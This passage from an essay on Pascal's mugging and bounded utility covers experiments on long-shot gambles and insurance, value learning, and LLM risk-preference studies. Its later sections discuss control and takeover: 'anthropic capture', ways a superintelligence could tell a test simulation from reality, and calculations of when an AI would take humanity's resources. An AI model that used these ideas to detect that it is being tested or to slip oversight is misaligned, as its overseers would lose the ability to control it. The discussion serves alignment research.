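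In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer auctioned the Petersburg game to economics students, who bid their own money. The median bid was €1.50 when the top prize was €250, €2.01 when it was €1,000 and €2.00 when it was €10,000. With no stated limit, it was €1.85. Each comparison between groups had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small difference, so these figures are less conclusive than they look. After a further experiment with 361 people, most of them students, Neugebauer concluded that people playing this game ignore chances smaller than about one in 32.

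Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine versions of the game, with a maximum of one to nine tosses. The game paid €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, doubling with each further toss, and nothing if heads never came. Each version had a fixed price, 25 cents below its average payout, and participants decided whether to play it with their own money. The experimenters then picked one of each person's nine decisions at random and carried it out.

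| Maximum tosses | Price | Top prize | Chance of losing money | Share who agreed to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 63% | 80% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 78% | 53% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 76% | 27% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 88% | 17% |

Between five tosses and seven, the share of people willing to play halved, even though the chance of losing money fell slightly. The price rose by €2, and the extra money bought only a one in 64 chance of €64 and a one in 128 chance of €128. Someone who ignored every chance smaller than one in 32 would accept the first five versions and reject the last four. The majority did that, although an ordinary dislike of risking larger sums would produce much the same pattern.

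So people turn down long shots that are slightly in their favour, which fits the first premise. But their refusal doesn't depend on the prize being godlike, because they refuse when the chance of winning is one in 512, about 20 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his word.

### Insurance against rare losses

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so paying him is more like buying insurance than a lottery ticket. The people Wilkinson mentioned would pay nothing for insurance, but other people pay far too much for it.

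In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. When the chance of the loss was high or moderate, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1 per cent, the lowest chance they tried, people split between bidding zero and bidding much more than the expected loss of four cents.

A second experiment raised the loss to $40, so a fair price for the insurance was 40 cents. The bids split again and stayed split over 50 rounds. Someone who faces a 1 per cent risk 50 times has only about a 40 per cent chance of ever seeing the loss happen, so both groups can still feel they were right after that much practice.

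The odds in that experiment were known, but nobody can say exactly how likely a mugger is to have magic powers. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) ran an insurance experiment with large sums and very small chances of loss. They told some people the exact chance and left it vague for others. In both conditions, many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the chance was vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Making the vague chance a thousand times larger had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how probable they thought the loss was.

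This is a problem for premise 1. If worried people pay about the same for protection against a remote danger as against one a thousand times less likely, a mugger can get their money by frightening them, even if his threat isn't believable. The results suggest that many people would ignore him and some would pay. However, the experiment didn't involve magic or astronomical numbers of victims, and a threat that sounds ridiculous may not frighten anyone.

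*Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, a review of insurance research, describes a similar split outside the laboratory, in the demand for catastrophe cover. It also describes people's enthusiasm for insuring against small financial losses. In the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation the paper discusses is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold.

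If there is such a threshold, it depends on how someone describes the risk. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) discuss getting people to take rare disasters more seriously by telling them the total chance over a longer period. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has about a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. The danger is the same, but the second figure is much harder to dismiss. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that whether the effect lasts is an open question.

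People also take precautions against risks far smaller than 1 per cent. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airliners. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and nobody thinks they are falling for a Pascal's mugging. But there are millions of flights a year, so an airline industry that ignored one-in-a-million risks would have crashes.

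Asteroids are a better example, because there is only one Earth to protect. The same post puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, yet astronomers look for such asteroids, and most people seem glad that they do. But astronomers can point to craters and calculate orbits, while a mugger can offer only his word. One commenter on the post argued that this is the real difference, and that acting on even a one in a trillion chance would be reasonable if the evidence for that figure were solid.

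### Described chances and experienced ones

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to small chances, and the best-known results point away from premise 1. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to put a cash value on gambles with stated odds. The median student valued a 1 per cent chance of $200 at $10, five times what it pays on average. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people overweight small probabilities, which helps to explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They fitted a formula to the answers. For gains, a stated probability p counts in the decision as if it were

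w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

If p is one in a thousand, the top of the fraction is 0.01479 and the bottom is 1.0234. The weight is therefore 0.01445, so a chance of one in a thousand counts as about 1.4 per cent, or 14 times its real size. Smaller chances are exaggerated even more.

| Stated chance | Weight under the formula | Times larger than the real chance |
|---|---|---|
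| 1 in 100 | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 4,600 | about 220 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 1 in 5.8 billion | about 1.7 million |

The last row is Pascal's credence in Bostrom's mugger. If Pascal followed the formula, he would value the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days at 174 million days instead of 100, and he would be even more willing to hand over his wallet. The full theory also raises the prize to the power of 0.88, so each extra unit of gain counts for slightly less, and it counts a loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Pascal would still accept, because the offer would be worth about 1.2 million units to him, against 2.25 for the day he gives up.

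Even the leverage penalty would fail, because the mugger would nearly double the value of his offer each time he made the promise ten times as large. The penalty makes the larger promise ten times less probable, but under the 1992 formula its weight falls only about fourfold, while the prize becomes 7.6 times as valuable.

The formula also gives the St. Petersburg game infinite value, though people offer less than $2 to play. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, show that the 1992 theory can give infinite value even to a game with a finite average payout. Suppose the prize starts at $1 and is multiplied by 1.8 with each tail, instead of doubling. This game pays $5 on average, but with Tversky and Kahneman's figures the theory values it above any sum of money.

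The formula shouldn't be relied on to predict what people do when the chances are this small. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to students' answers about gambles with probabilities no lower than one in a hundred and prizes no higher than $400. Pascal's credence is a hundred trillion times smaller than the lowest probability they tested. If a mugging depends on a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal prior gives that hypothesis a probability of about 10^-301, 299 orders of magnitude below the tested range. In their original theory of 1979, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people simplify a gamble before weighing it up, and that they discard extremely unlikely outcomes at that stage.

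Lotteries provide some evidence from between these two cases. Millions of people pay $2 for a one in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot in Powerball, an American lottery. But if they followed the 1992 formula, they would value that chance at a $100 million jackpot as much as $135 in cash, and no lottery could charge anything like that. Most players spend a few dollars, enjoy imagining what they would do with the money and don't reorganise their lives around the draw. Their odds are also about 34 million times better than those Pascal gave the mugger, and they have seen other people win.

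In all these cases, people can read or look up the odds. They often behave differently when they have to learn the odds from experience. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, the first gamble gave a 2.5 per cent chance of 32 points and the second gave a 25 per cent chance of 3 points, so the first was worth slightly more on average. Half the students read a description of the odds, and 64 per cent of them chose the first gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see how many points it gave before making one choice that counted. Only 12 per cent of them chose the first gamble.

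Many of these students had probably never seen the large prize. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, and someone who tries the long shot seven times has an 84 per cent chance of getting nothing all seven times. Small samples explain much of this gap between described and experienced odds, though they don't account for every such gap.

Nobody has learned the odds of a Pascal's mugging by going through it repeatedly. But people have long experience of strangers who promise a lot in return for a little money, and none of those strangers has turned out to have magic powers. People who see the mugger as another such stranger will give his promise no weight, while those who see a gamble with a stated chance of one in 10 quadrillion might give it too much.

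### Is religion a counterexample?

Lottery players risk a few dollars, but religious people have given up much more for a god. They fast, give away a tenth of their income, renounce marriage and sometimes die for their faith. If some of them do this for a god they consider extremely improbable, premise 1 is false.

Most religious believers presumably don't consider their god improbable. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in ten that her religion is true, and that heaven would be a hundred times as good as everything she gives up for it. The expected value of practicing is then ten times that of what she gives up. Practicing is ordinary prudence, and it would make sense even if her utility had a fairly low upper limit. The same reasoning applies to people who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, most of whom don't think the risk is remote,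 according to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*.

Long before Pascal, people reasoned about religion in terms of stakes and chances. James Franklin, who has surveyed this reasoning, argues that it was a serious part of religious life. He compares people choosing a religion to safety engineers at a nuclear power plant. Both, he says, have to consider a realistic range of possibilities, which for religion excludes the strange gods that philosophers invent. If he is right, the people who used these arguments had in mind gods they thought might well exist, so we can learn little from their conduct about how people respond to unlikely ones.

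How believers treat gods they find very improbable would be more revealing. Christians rarely keep the Ramadan fast in case Islam is true, for example. But hedging might offend the god they believe in, so even believers who took tiny chances seriously could have good reason not to do it. Atheists have no such god to offend, and most of them still don't go to church in case one exists. Some people with little or no faith do have a child baptised or pray in an emergency, just in case, but like buying a lottery ticket, this requires very little of them.

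To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how probable people think their religion is and how much they sacrifice for it. Surveys usually record belief in phrases such as "fairly certain" or "do not believe", which don't show whether someone's credence is one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion. Someone who gave up a career for a god might be taking a reasonable gamble if she thought the god had a one in a thousand chance of existing, but she would be an exception to premise 1 if she thought the chance was one in a quadrillion.

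The most likely exceptions may be people with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that often involves religious fears. A sufferer might repeat a prayer for hours because he can't rule out having said it wrongly, even while admitting that God would probably not mind. He seems to let a remote possibility of terrible punishment determine how he spends his day. It is hard to tell whether he thinks the punishment unlikely and acts on the possibility anyway, or whether fear has made it seem likely to him. Either way, clinicians treat his condition as an illness, and Freeman would presumably call him "broken", like the apple-eater.

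## Whether choices like these reveal bounded values

Even if nearly everyone ignores unlikely gods, their reasons may differ. According to Premise 2, the best explanation is a limit on how much anything can matter to them. Suppose Bostrom's mugger offers four people 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for one, and all four refuse.

- Anna's utility has a ceiling. An extra day is worth one unit to her, but no number of extra days is worth more than a million units. She gives the promise a credence of one in 10 quadrillion.
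- Ben values every day equally, but he finds the promise so incredible that his credence is below one in 1,000 quadrillion.
- Clara values every day equally and has the same credence as Anna, but she ignores any chance below one in a trillion.
- Dan values every day equally and also has Anna's credence. He would accept if he worked out the expected gain, but he is late for a train.

A few more offers would tell them apart. Each one costs a single happy day.

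| Offer | Anna | Ben | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's promise, in the street | No | No | No | No |
| The same promise, with the sum written out and an evening to think | No | No | No | Yes |
| A lottery they all trust, with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion days (sum written out) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same lottery, but with a one in a billion chance of 100 billion days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

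Dan changes his mind when he sees the sum, Ben when he no longer has to trust a mugger, and Clara when the odds improve, even though the expected gain is still 100 days.

Anna refuses every time, but so would someone who disliked lotteries or had a much higher threshold than Clara's. A better test for a ceiling uses odds that hardly anyone ignores. Anna would not give up thirty years of happy life for a one in a hundred chance of any number of extra days, because that chance is worth at most 10,000 units to her and thirty years contain almost 11,000 days. The others would accept the trade once the prize reached about 3,000 years.

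Nobody could run this test. Even if someone could, they would have to name a prize, and a refusal would show only that this prize was too small to justify the loss. If the value of extra days grew as their logarithm, a person who counted each lost day as one unit would keep refusing until the prize reached a number of days with nearly half a million digits, even though her utility had no upper limit. No number of refusals can rule out that a larger prize would have tempted her.

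### What a refused coin toss implies

Bets on a coin avoid some of these difficulties, since few people ignore a chance of one half and anyone can check a coin. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, considered someone who maximises expected utility and never values an extra dollar more than the one before it. He proved that if she would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

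Let one unit be the utility she gains from winning $110. She refuses the bet, so losing $100 must lower her utility by at least one unit.

Now suppose she were $110 richer. She would still refuse, so another $110 can be worth no more than the last $100 she gained. Those are the least valuable dollars of the $110, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit. By the same reasoning, the next $110 is worth at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The series

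1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …

adds up to 11, so no prize can be worth more than 11 units to her.

Each further $100 she loses hurts more than the last. If she were $100 poorer, she would still refuse to risk $100 to win $110, so losing another $100 must hurt her at least as much as gaining $110 would help. That $110 would restore the $100 she had lost, worth at least one unit, and add ten dollars more, worth at least 1/11 of a unit. The second $100 is therefore worth at least 1.09 units to her. Repeating the argument gives at least 1.19 units for the third $100, 1.30 for the fourth, and 2.20 for the tenth. Losing $1,000 takes away more than 15 units in total, while winning can't add more than 11, so she refuses the bet however large the prize.

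Taken literally, an everyday refusal does reveal a ceiling, but an absurdly low one. All the money in the world would be worth at most 11 times as much to her as the next $110. Yet people who turn down the small bet would often accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a million. Their caution must come from something other than the shape of their utility for wealth, and Rabin suspected loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, losing $100 is as bad as winning $225 is good. A person who felt this way about every sum would refuse the $110 bet but risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,250, and her utility would have no ceiling.

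The theorem also sets no lower bound on her utility. Each further $100 she loses hurts her more than the last, so if her debts could grow without limit, the harm they did her would too. Promises of vast wealth would not sway her, but Yudkowsky's mugger makes threats, so she might still give him her money.

Nobody has watched a person refuse a bet at every level of wealth. Suppose someone would refuse this bet only until she was about $10,000 richer. Her utility then need not be bounded, because it could rise steadily from that point on. But she would still have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $2.5 million.

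James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who helped to run the Magdeburg experiment, argued that the theorem is a problem only if utility depends on a person's total wealth (summarised in Schechter 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). If it depends on income, meaning what she gains or loses on this occasion, then refusing the same bet at different levels of wealth is evidence about the same small part of the scale each time. This may rescue expected utility, but it also means that we can't learn anything about vast prizes from small bets. Giving up expected utility doesn't make it safe to extrapolate from small bets to vast prizes either, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to other theories of choice.

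The Magdeburg results also don't show that people's values are bounded. In that study, 83 per cent of participants wouldn't pay €8.75 for the nine-toss game. If every euro counted equally up to a ceiling, the ceiling would have to be below €384 to explain their refusal, but presumably all of them would rather have €1,000 than €400.

### Values and errors

Loss aversion could be part of what a person values, if losses hurt her more than gains please her, or it could be an error, if she only expects them to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle questions like this.

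They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, together with a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what she would do in every possible situation, so no further offers, including the ones in the table, could add anything. Even then, many accounts fit a man who refuses the mugger:

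- His values are bounded and he acts on them correctly.
- His values are unbounded, but he neglects tiny chances.
- He wants nothing at all, and would behave the same way whatever he wanted.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, at every moment, for its own sake.
- He longs to give his wallet to muggers, and always does the opposite of what would satisfy him.

The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. The formal result covers only rewards between −1 and 1, but the same argument works for unbounded rewards.

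Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor does not eliminate all the silly accounts, because some of them are among the simplest when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, as in the universal prior. A program that describes the man's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to specify that he wants nothing, or that he wants whatever he does. Reversing both his wants and his competence takes little more than two minus signs. A sensible account has to be longer because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and a full account would have to record that this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine.

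One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. But whoever invented it would already need to know the right account. One could also treat biases as the best use of a limited brain, so that Dan's hurried refusal would not be a mistake for someone like him. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

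A more natural reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope a machine would need only a few to learn the rest from data. They claim only that observation and simplicity aren't enough to solve the problem, not that it is hopeless.

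So the argument from human conduct needs a normative assumption too. A plausible one is that a choice isn't an error if people stand by it once they understand the odds and have had time to think. On this assumption, Dan's refusal would be a mistake, while Anna's would express her values. But people's considered judgements can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which common preferences violate one of Savage's axioms. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. With Pascal's mugging, people's verdicts might depend on whether they heard Wilkinson's case or Freeman's first.

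### Observed and endorsed preferences

Freeman held that a person's conduct, not introspection, shows what their utility function is, whereas endoself appealed to the preferences he endorsed on reflection.

Freeman objected that you can't predict anything from a utility function without a way of making decisions, and that endoself had none that worked for an unbounded function. endoself replied that he knew enough about what the right decision theory would look like to say his utility would not be bounded.

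Freeman was right that a utility function isn't enough by itself, but for the same reason he couldn't infer a bounded function from endoself's conduct without assuming something about how endoself made decisions. Conduct can also be a poor guide to what someone cares about. For example, an addict who phones his dealer while dreading the next morning is acting on a preference he would rather not have.

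Freeman also considered what people would prefer on reflection, not only their conduct. If somebody wanted an unbounded utility function because he falsely believed it could work, Freeman said, the best way to help him would be to give him what he would want if he had true beliefs. On this view, what endoself really wants depends partly on mathematics, including whether anyone can find a tolerable way around results like Christiano's.

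### Teaching values to a machine

The disagreement has practical consequences for *value learning*, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do and say. *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007) proposed such a machine. It would estimate how much each person gained or lost from an action, multiply the gains by a "compassion" coefficient and the losses by a "respect" coefficient, and add the results. If the coefficients were equal, Freeman explained, the machine would take money or even internal organs from one person whenever someone else needed them slightly more. He guessed that respect should count about ten times as much as compassion. This would do little to stop a mugger, because a bystander's loss of five dollars would count ten times as much, and the mugger would only need to promise ten times as much to offset it.

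Freeman also gave the machine a finite time horizon. A correspondent had suggested making it care less about later years instead. Freeman objected that if the machine discounted the future by 10 per cent a year while the economy grew by 20 per cent, it would keep putting off everyone's enjoyment, because waiting another year would always look better. He also didn't know how to limit the machine's search without a horizon. A horizon would exclude nearly all of an endless heaven, but a god could still promise a vast reward within it.

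Pascal's wager worried him even then. If Heaven and Hell affected a decision about buying apples, he wrote, "the outcome seems difficult to predict". *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* (Peter, 2007), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, quoted this and replied that unpredictability here needn't be a fault. Humans have a poor record of reasoning about very small probabilities, so Peter thought they were more likely to be getting Pascal's wager wrong than a rational machine would be, if it could infer most of what people value from their behaviour.

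But the machine can't infer what people value from their choices without first assuming which choices are mistakes. Suppose two machines watch Pascal refuse the mugger, and both know he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The first assumes that he weighs odds correctly, and concludes that he values 1,000 quadrillion happy days at less than 10 quadrillion times what the mugger asks for. The second assumes that he neglects tiny chances, so it learns nothing from his refusal about how he values long lives and keeps its default view that every day counts equally. If the mugger then offers each machine the same bargain on Pascal's behalf, the first declines and the second pays. A machine that was unsure which assumption was right and averaged the two utility functions would also pay if the prize were large enough.

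### What language models do

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up people's attitudes to long shots without anyone giving them a utility function. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that they acquire the rules of thumb that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, describes, along with human language. But *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither prospect theory nor expected utility captured the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. Researchers can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices, and *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) sensibly recommends checking that the function predicts a model's choices well before using it to interpret them.

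It helps to know what the model believes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks, treated the answers as the models' credences, and found that the models' decisions approximately maximised expected utility given those credences. If we could trust such answers about a mugger, they would help us distinguish a model like Ben from one like Anna.

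In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models, the newest from April 2026, what they would pay for a St. Petersburg game with a smallest prize of $2. Nearly all named a finite price, and the median was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the experimenters allowed in the answers. These prices look like human caution.

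The experimenters then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an average payout of $21. About nine in ten models bid exactly that, although this count includes any infinite bids. The unlimited game never pays less than the limited one and sometimes pays more, so it makes no sense to bid more for the limited game. But in the runs with more randomness, at least 11 of the 28 models must have bid more for it, because half the finite bids for the unlimited game were $10 or less. No utility function on which more money is better, bounded or unbounded, could produce both bids.

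In another version, the models had $10,000 and could play the unlimited game 100 times. About half were willing to pay $100 a game, which would use all their money and give them a more than 95% chance of ending up worse off. Huang and colleagues also asked the models to imagine being human. In the runs with the least randomness, this increased the number of response patterns they classed as human-like from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left most patterns unchanged. They based this classification on earlier research and did not ask people the same questions.

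The low bids may only show that the models have learned what people usually say about a famous puzzle. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who did run a matching experiment with people, found that 20 language models fell into two groups, conversational models and reasoning models. The reasoning models tended towards rational choice, defined as maximising the expected payoff. If that tendency extends to very long odds, training a model to reason could remove some of the caution it picked up from human writing.

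## Whether a superintelligent agent would be in the same position as a person

Even if people's values are bounded and not mistaken, premise 4 may be false, because a superintelligent agent would think faster than a person, know more and decide for far more people.

### Searching through the gods

Freeman worried that the agent's decisions would depend on whichever unlikely gods had come up most recently. If the agent talked to the public, the last person to describe a god to it could control it. The commenter who answered him expected a capable agent to estimate the total effect of an action without going through the gods one at a time.

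Shulman's defence of lunch already works this way, but it covers only actions that help with nearly every goal. To choose between two equally useful actions, the agent has to weigh the gods on each side rather than just count them.

Suppose there are a million possible gods. After allowing for how improbable each one is, 999,999 of them each make eating an apple better by one unit. The remaining god punishes apple-eaters, which makes eating worse by ten million units. The agent should therefore not eat the apple, even though nearly all the gods favour eating it. If the agent examined only a random thousand of them, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the exception and wrongly concluding that it should eat.

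A faster computer could check all million possible gods, and it could look for the most extreme ones first. But the universal prior includes infinitely many hypotheses. De Blanc's first theorem implies that however far the agent has searched, there are always more hypotheses ahead that would each change the running total by at least one unit, so the sum never converges and the agent has no total to estimate.

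An agent with bounded utility can know when to stop examining hypotheses. Suppose its utilities run from 0 to 1 and the hypotheses it has examined cover all but a trillionth of the probability. The remaining hypotheses can change the difference in expected utility between two actions by at most a trillionth. If the actions already differ by more than that, examining the rest can't change which one is better.

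So the reply to Freeman works only if the agent's prior and utility function make the sums converge, which extra intelligence can't do.

Extra intelligence may even make things worse. A commenter under Sotala's post argued that people escape the problem because they have no real prior, meaning a probability assigned to every possible state of affairs. Another commenter replied that this doesn't help anyone build a machine, and that an ideal Solomonoff reasoner with unlimited computing power would pay.

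### Better evidence for powerful beings

People ignore the mugger partly because they are sure he is lying. A superintelligence might study physics and conclude that some beings with godlike powers are real. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be aliens in an infinite universe, gods, superintelligences that humans will build, or whoever is running the simulation we live in.

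The last possibility comes from Bostrom's simulation argument. Suppose civilisations like ours usually survive long enough to build enormous computers, and use some of them to simulate histories like ours in detail. There might then be a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and someone who couldn't tell which kind they were in should think they are almost certainly in a simulation. Perhaps few civilisations get that far, or few would run such simulations, but it is hard to be confident enough of either to make the probability tiny. The philosopher David Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation above 25 per cent, more than a quadrillion times the probability Pascal gave to the claim made by Bostrom's mugger.

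A powerful being affects what an agent should do only if it responds to the agent's actions and the agent can work out what it wants. Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may have norms, and that a superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering them and understanding the reasons to comply. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, says this requires advanced civilisations to be rational in some sense we would recognise, coordinate across huge distances, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

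This could fail in many ways. The civilisations might hide from each other, refuse on principle to interfere, or switch themselves off for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. But if an agent gave each of those five assumptions a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be about 3 per cent. Even an agent with a ceiling on its utility can't ignore a 3 per cent chance of something very important.

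An agent that believes in a powerful being might still not act very differently if it has no idea what the being would reward. One forum contributor, who now thinks it more likely than before that they are in a simulation, says the main practical effect is that they write with possible simulators in mind as an extra audience.

### Anthropic capture

Some researchers hope that a machine's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation could keep it under control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called it "anthropic capture" when an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to act in ways its simulators will reward. If it suspects that they are testing whether it is safe, it has a reason to behave well even when no human could stop it. The forum post *A neglected alignment strategy* argues that any civilisation capable of releasing a superintelligence would first run extensive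 tests in simulation, so a superintelligence could never be sure that its release was real.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have heard a version of this plan from AI researchers, some of them senior. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it no longer trusted any world to be the real one. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, their reply in If Anyone Builds It, argues that the AI would notice when it reached reality. The real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The AI could also make a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market and watch a billion human trades respond to it over the next day. Testers could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but they would struggle to fake a real market's reaction to a superintelligence.

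This seems right about any test that humans could build, because people who have not yet created a superintelligence can't simulate a whole civilisation to test one. But that doesn't rule out simulators with vastly more computing power than our world appears to contain, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might worry about them a little.

They don't think this worry would save us. The AI would have no particular reason to believe that such simulators cared how it treated humans. It would have to weigh the slight chance that they did against the resources humans control, which would be very useful to it early on. It would also have to consider equally strange possibilities on the other side, such as an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill us.

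Whether those possibilities cancel depends on the AI's utility function. Suppose taking our resources is worth one unit to the AI, and simulators who reward sparing us would offer the same reward, R units, as simulators who reward killing us. Suppose also that the AI thinks the first kind of simulator is more probable than the second by one in a million. Sparing us then has an expected benefit of R/1,000,000, so the AI should spare us if R is more than a million.

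If a superintelligent agent's utility is unbounded, some possible reward from simulators is always large enough to make it spare us. If its utility can never rise more than 100,000 units above what it already expects, no reward is large enough, and the agent takes our resources. But if an agent with unbounded utility thinks simulators who want us dead are more probable than those who want us spared, it has an overwhelming reason to kill us. Anthropic capture therefore works best on the kind of agent that Pascal's muggers can exploit, and the agent's designers would be relying on a tiny difference in probability that they couldn't check.

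Some AIs might not respond to simulators at all. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers an AI that ends up wanting only to make paperclips because its designers failed to give it the goals they intended. It might value only paperclips that it caused to exist, and its design might lead it to discount the possibility of being in a simulation. His remedy is to give the AI a second goal that distant superintelligences can help to satisfy. Leaving out a tiny extra term, its utility when things go well would be

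U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂).

Here U₁ measures success at its main goal, and U₂ could be the fraction of distant AIs that have made a "cookie", an object that takes them almost no resources to make, such as a particular data file. The number γ sets how much the cookies matter. Distant AIs could make cookies in return for influence over what our AI does. The two sides would never communicate, and each would act on its prediction of the other. The hope is that some distant AIs would use their influence to help the humans who live near our AI.

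If γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, the formula implies that the AI would give up about 100 million of them to raise the fraction of cookie-makers by one percentage point. Bostrom gives a figure ten times larger, which doesn't match his formula. An agent like this would take remote powers seriously, but only up to a limit its designers had chosen. U₂ can never exceed 1, so all the distant AIs together can't raise the AI's utility by more than 10 per cent.

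The scale of U₂ poses a difficulty. If U₂ instead measured the fraction of all regions of space that contained a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 had a superintelligence to make one, the distant AIs could hardly change U₂, so our AI would ignore them.

### Gods an agent could build or meet

Someone in the discussion of Freeman's post pointed out that we might be able to build a god ourselves. Freeman called this a "likely god" and agreed that it was a little different from an unlikely one. It might have as much power, but people have ordinary evidence that it could exist, and their actions affect it in ways they can partly understand. A person may never have to make a decision about a likely god, but a superintelligence might have to decide what its own successor should be like.

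Suppose a superintelligent agent's design for its successor has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would kill ten billion people. With the bounded function U(n) = n/(n + 10^10), saving that many people has a utility of 0.5, so removing the flaw has an expected utility of 0.005, about the same as saving 50 million people for certain. The agent would have good reason to put a great deal of effort into removing the flaw, and nobody would call this a case of Pascal's mugging.

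Likely gods can also affect trivial decisions. One participant asked what Freeman would do if an experiment showed that lunch made people mentally slow in the afternoon, and suggested that someone working on a benevolent superintelligence would surely start skipping it. Freeman was concerned with more obscure connections, such as the chance that choosing an apple over a pear might, through an absurd chain of accidents, alter a detail of the machine that people eventually build. He counted an improbable small change to a likely god as another unlikely god, and thought that an agent with unbounded utility would have to analyse all such changes before it ate anything.

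endoself's reply, that his research was a far better bet than any obscure path, is a good one for somebody choosing a career. It doesn't help with the apple and the pear, where no likely path favours either fruit and only the obscure ones are left. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the chance that the fruit matters is one in 10^30, a bounded agent knows that those paths can't be worth more than 10^-30, and it can choose the fruit it prefers.

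A superintelligence might also meet other superintelligences that it didn't build. If Anyone Builds It predicts that they would be fairly evenly matched, because there is probably a limit to the technology the universe allows, and a superintelligence would reach it quickly compared with the time it takes to travel between galaxies. On this view, the agent's neighbours would be powerful but would not be gods to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason for those neighbours to care what the agent had done to humans. Bostrom is more open to the idea that existing powers would judge a newcomer by its conduct, and thinks they might prefer one that cooperates and is satisfied with limited resources.

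### Deciding for billions

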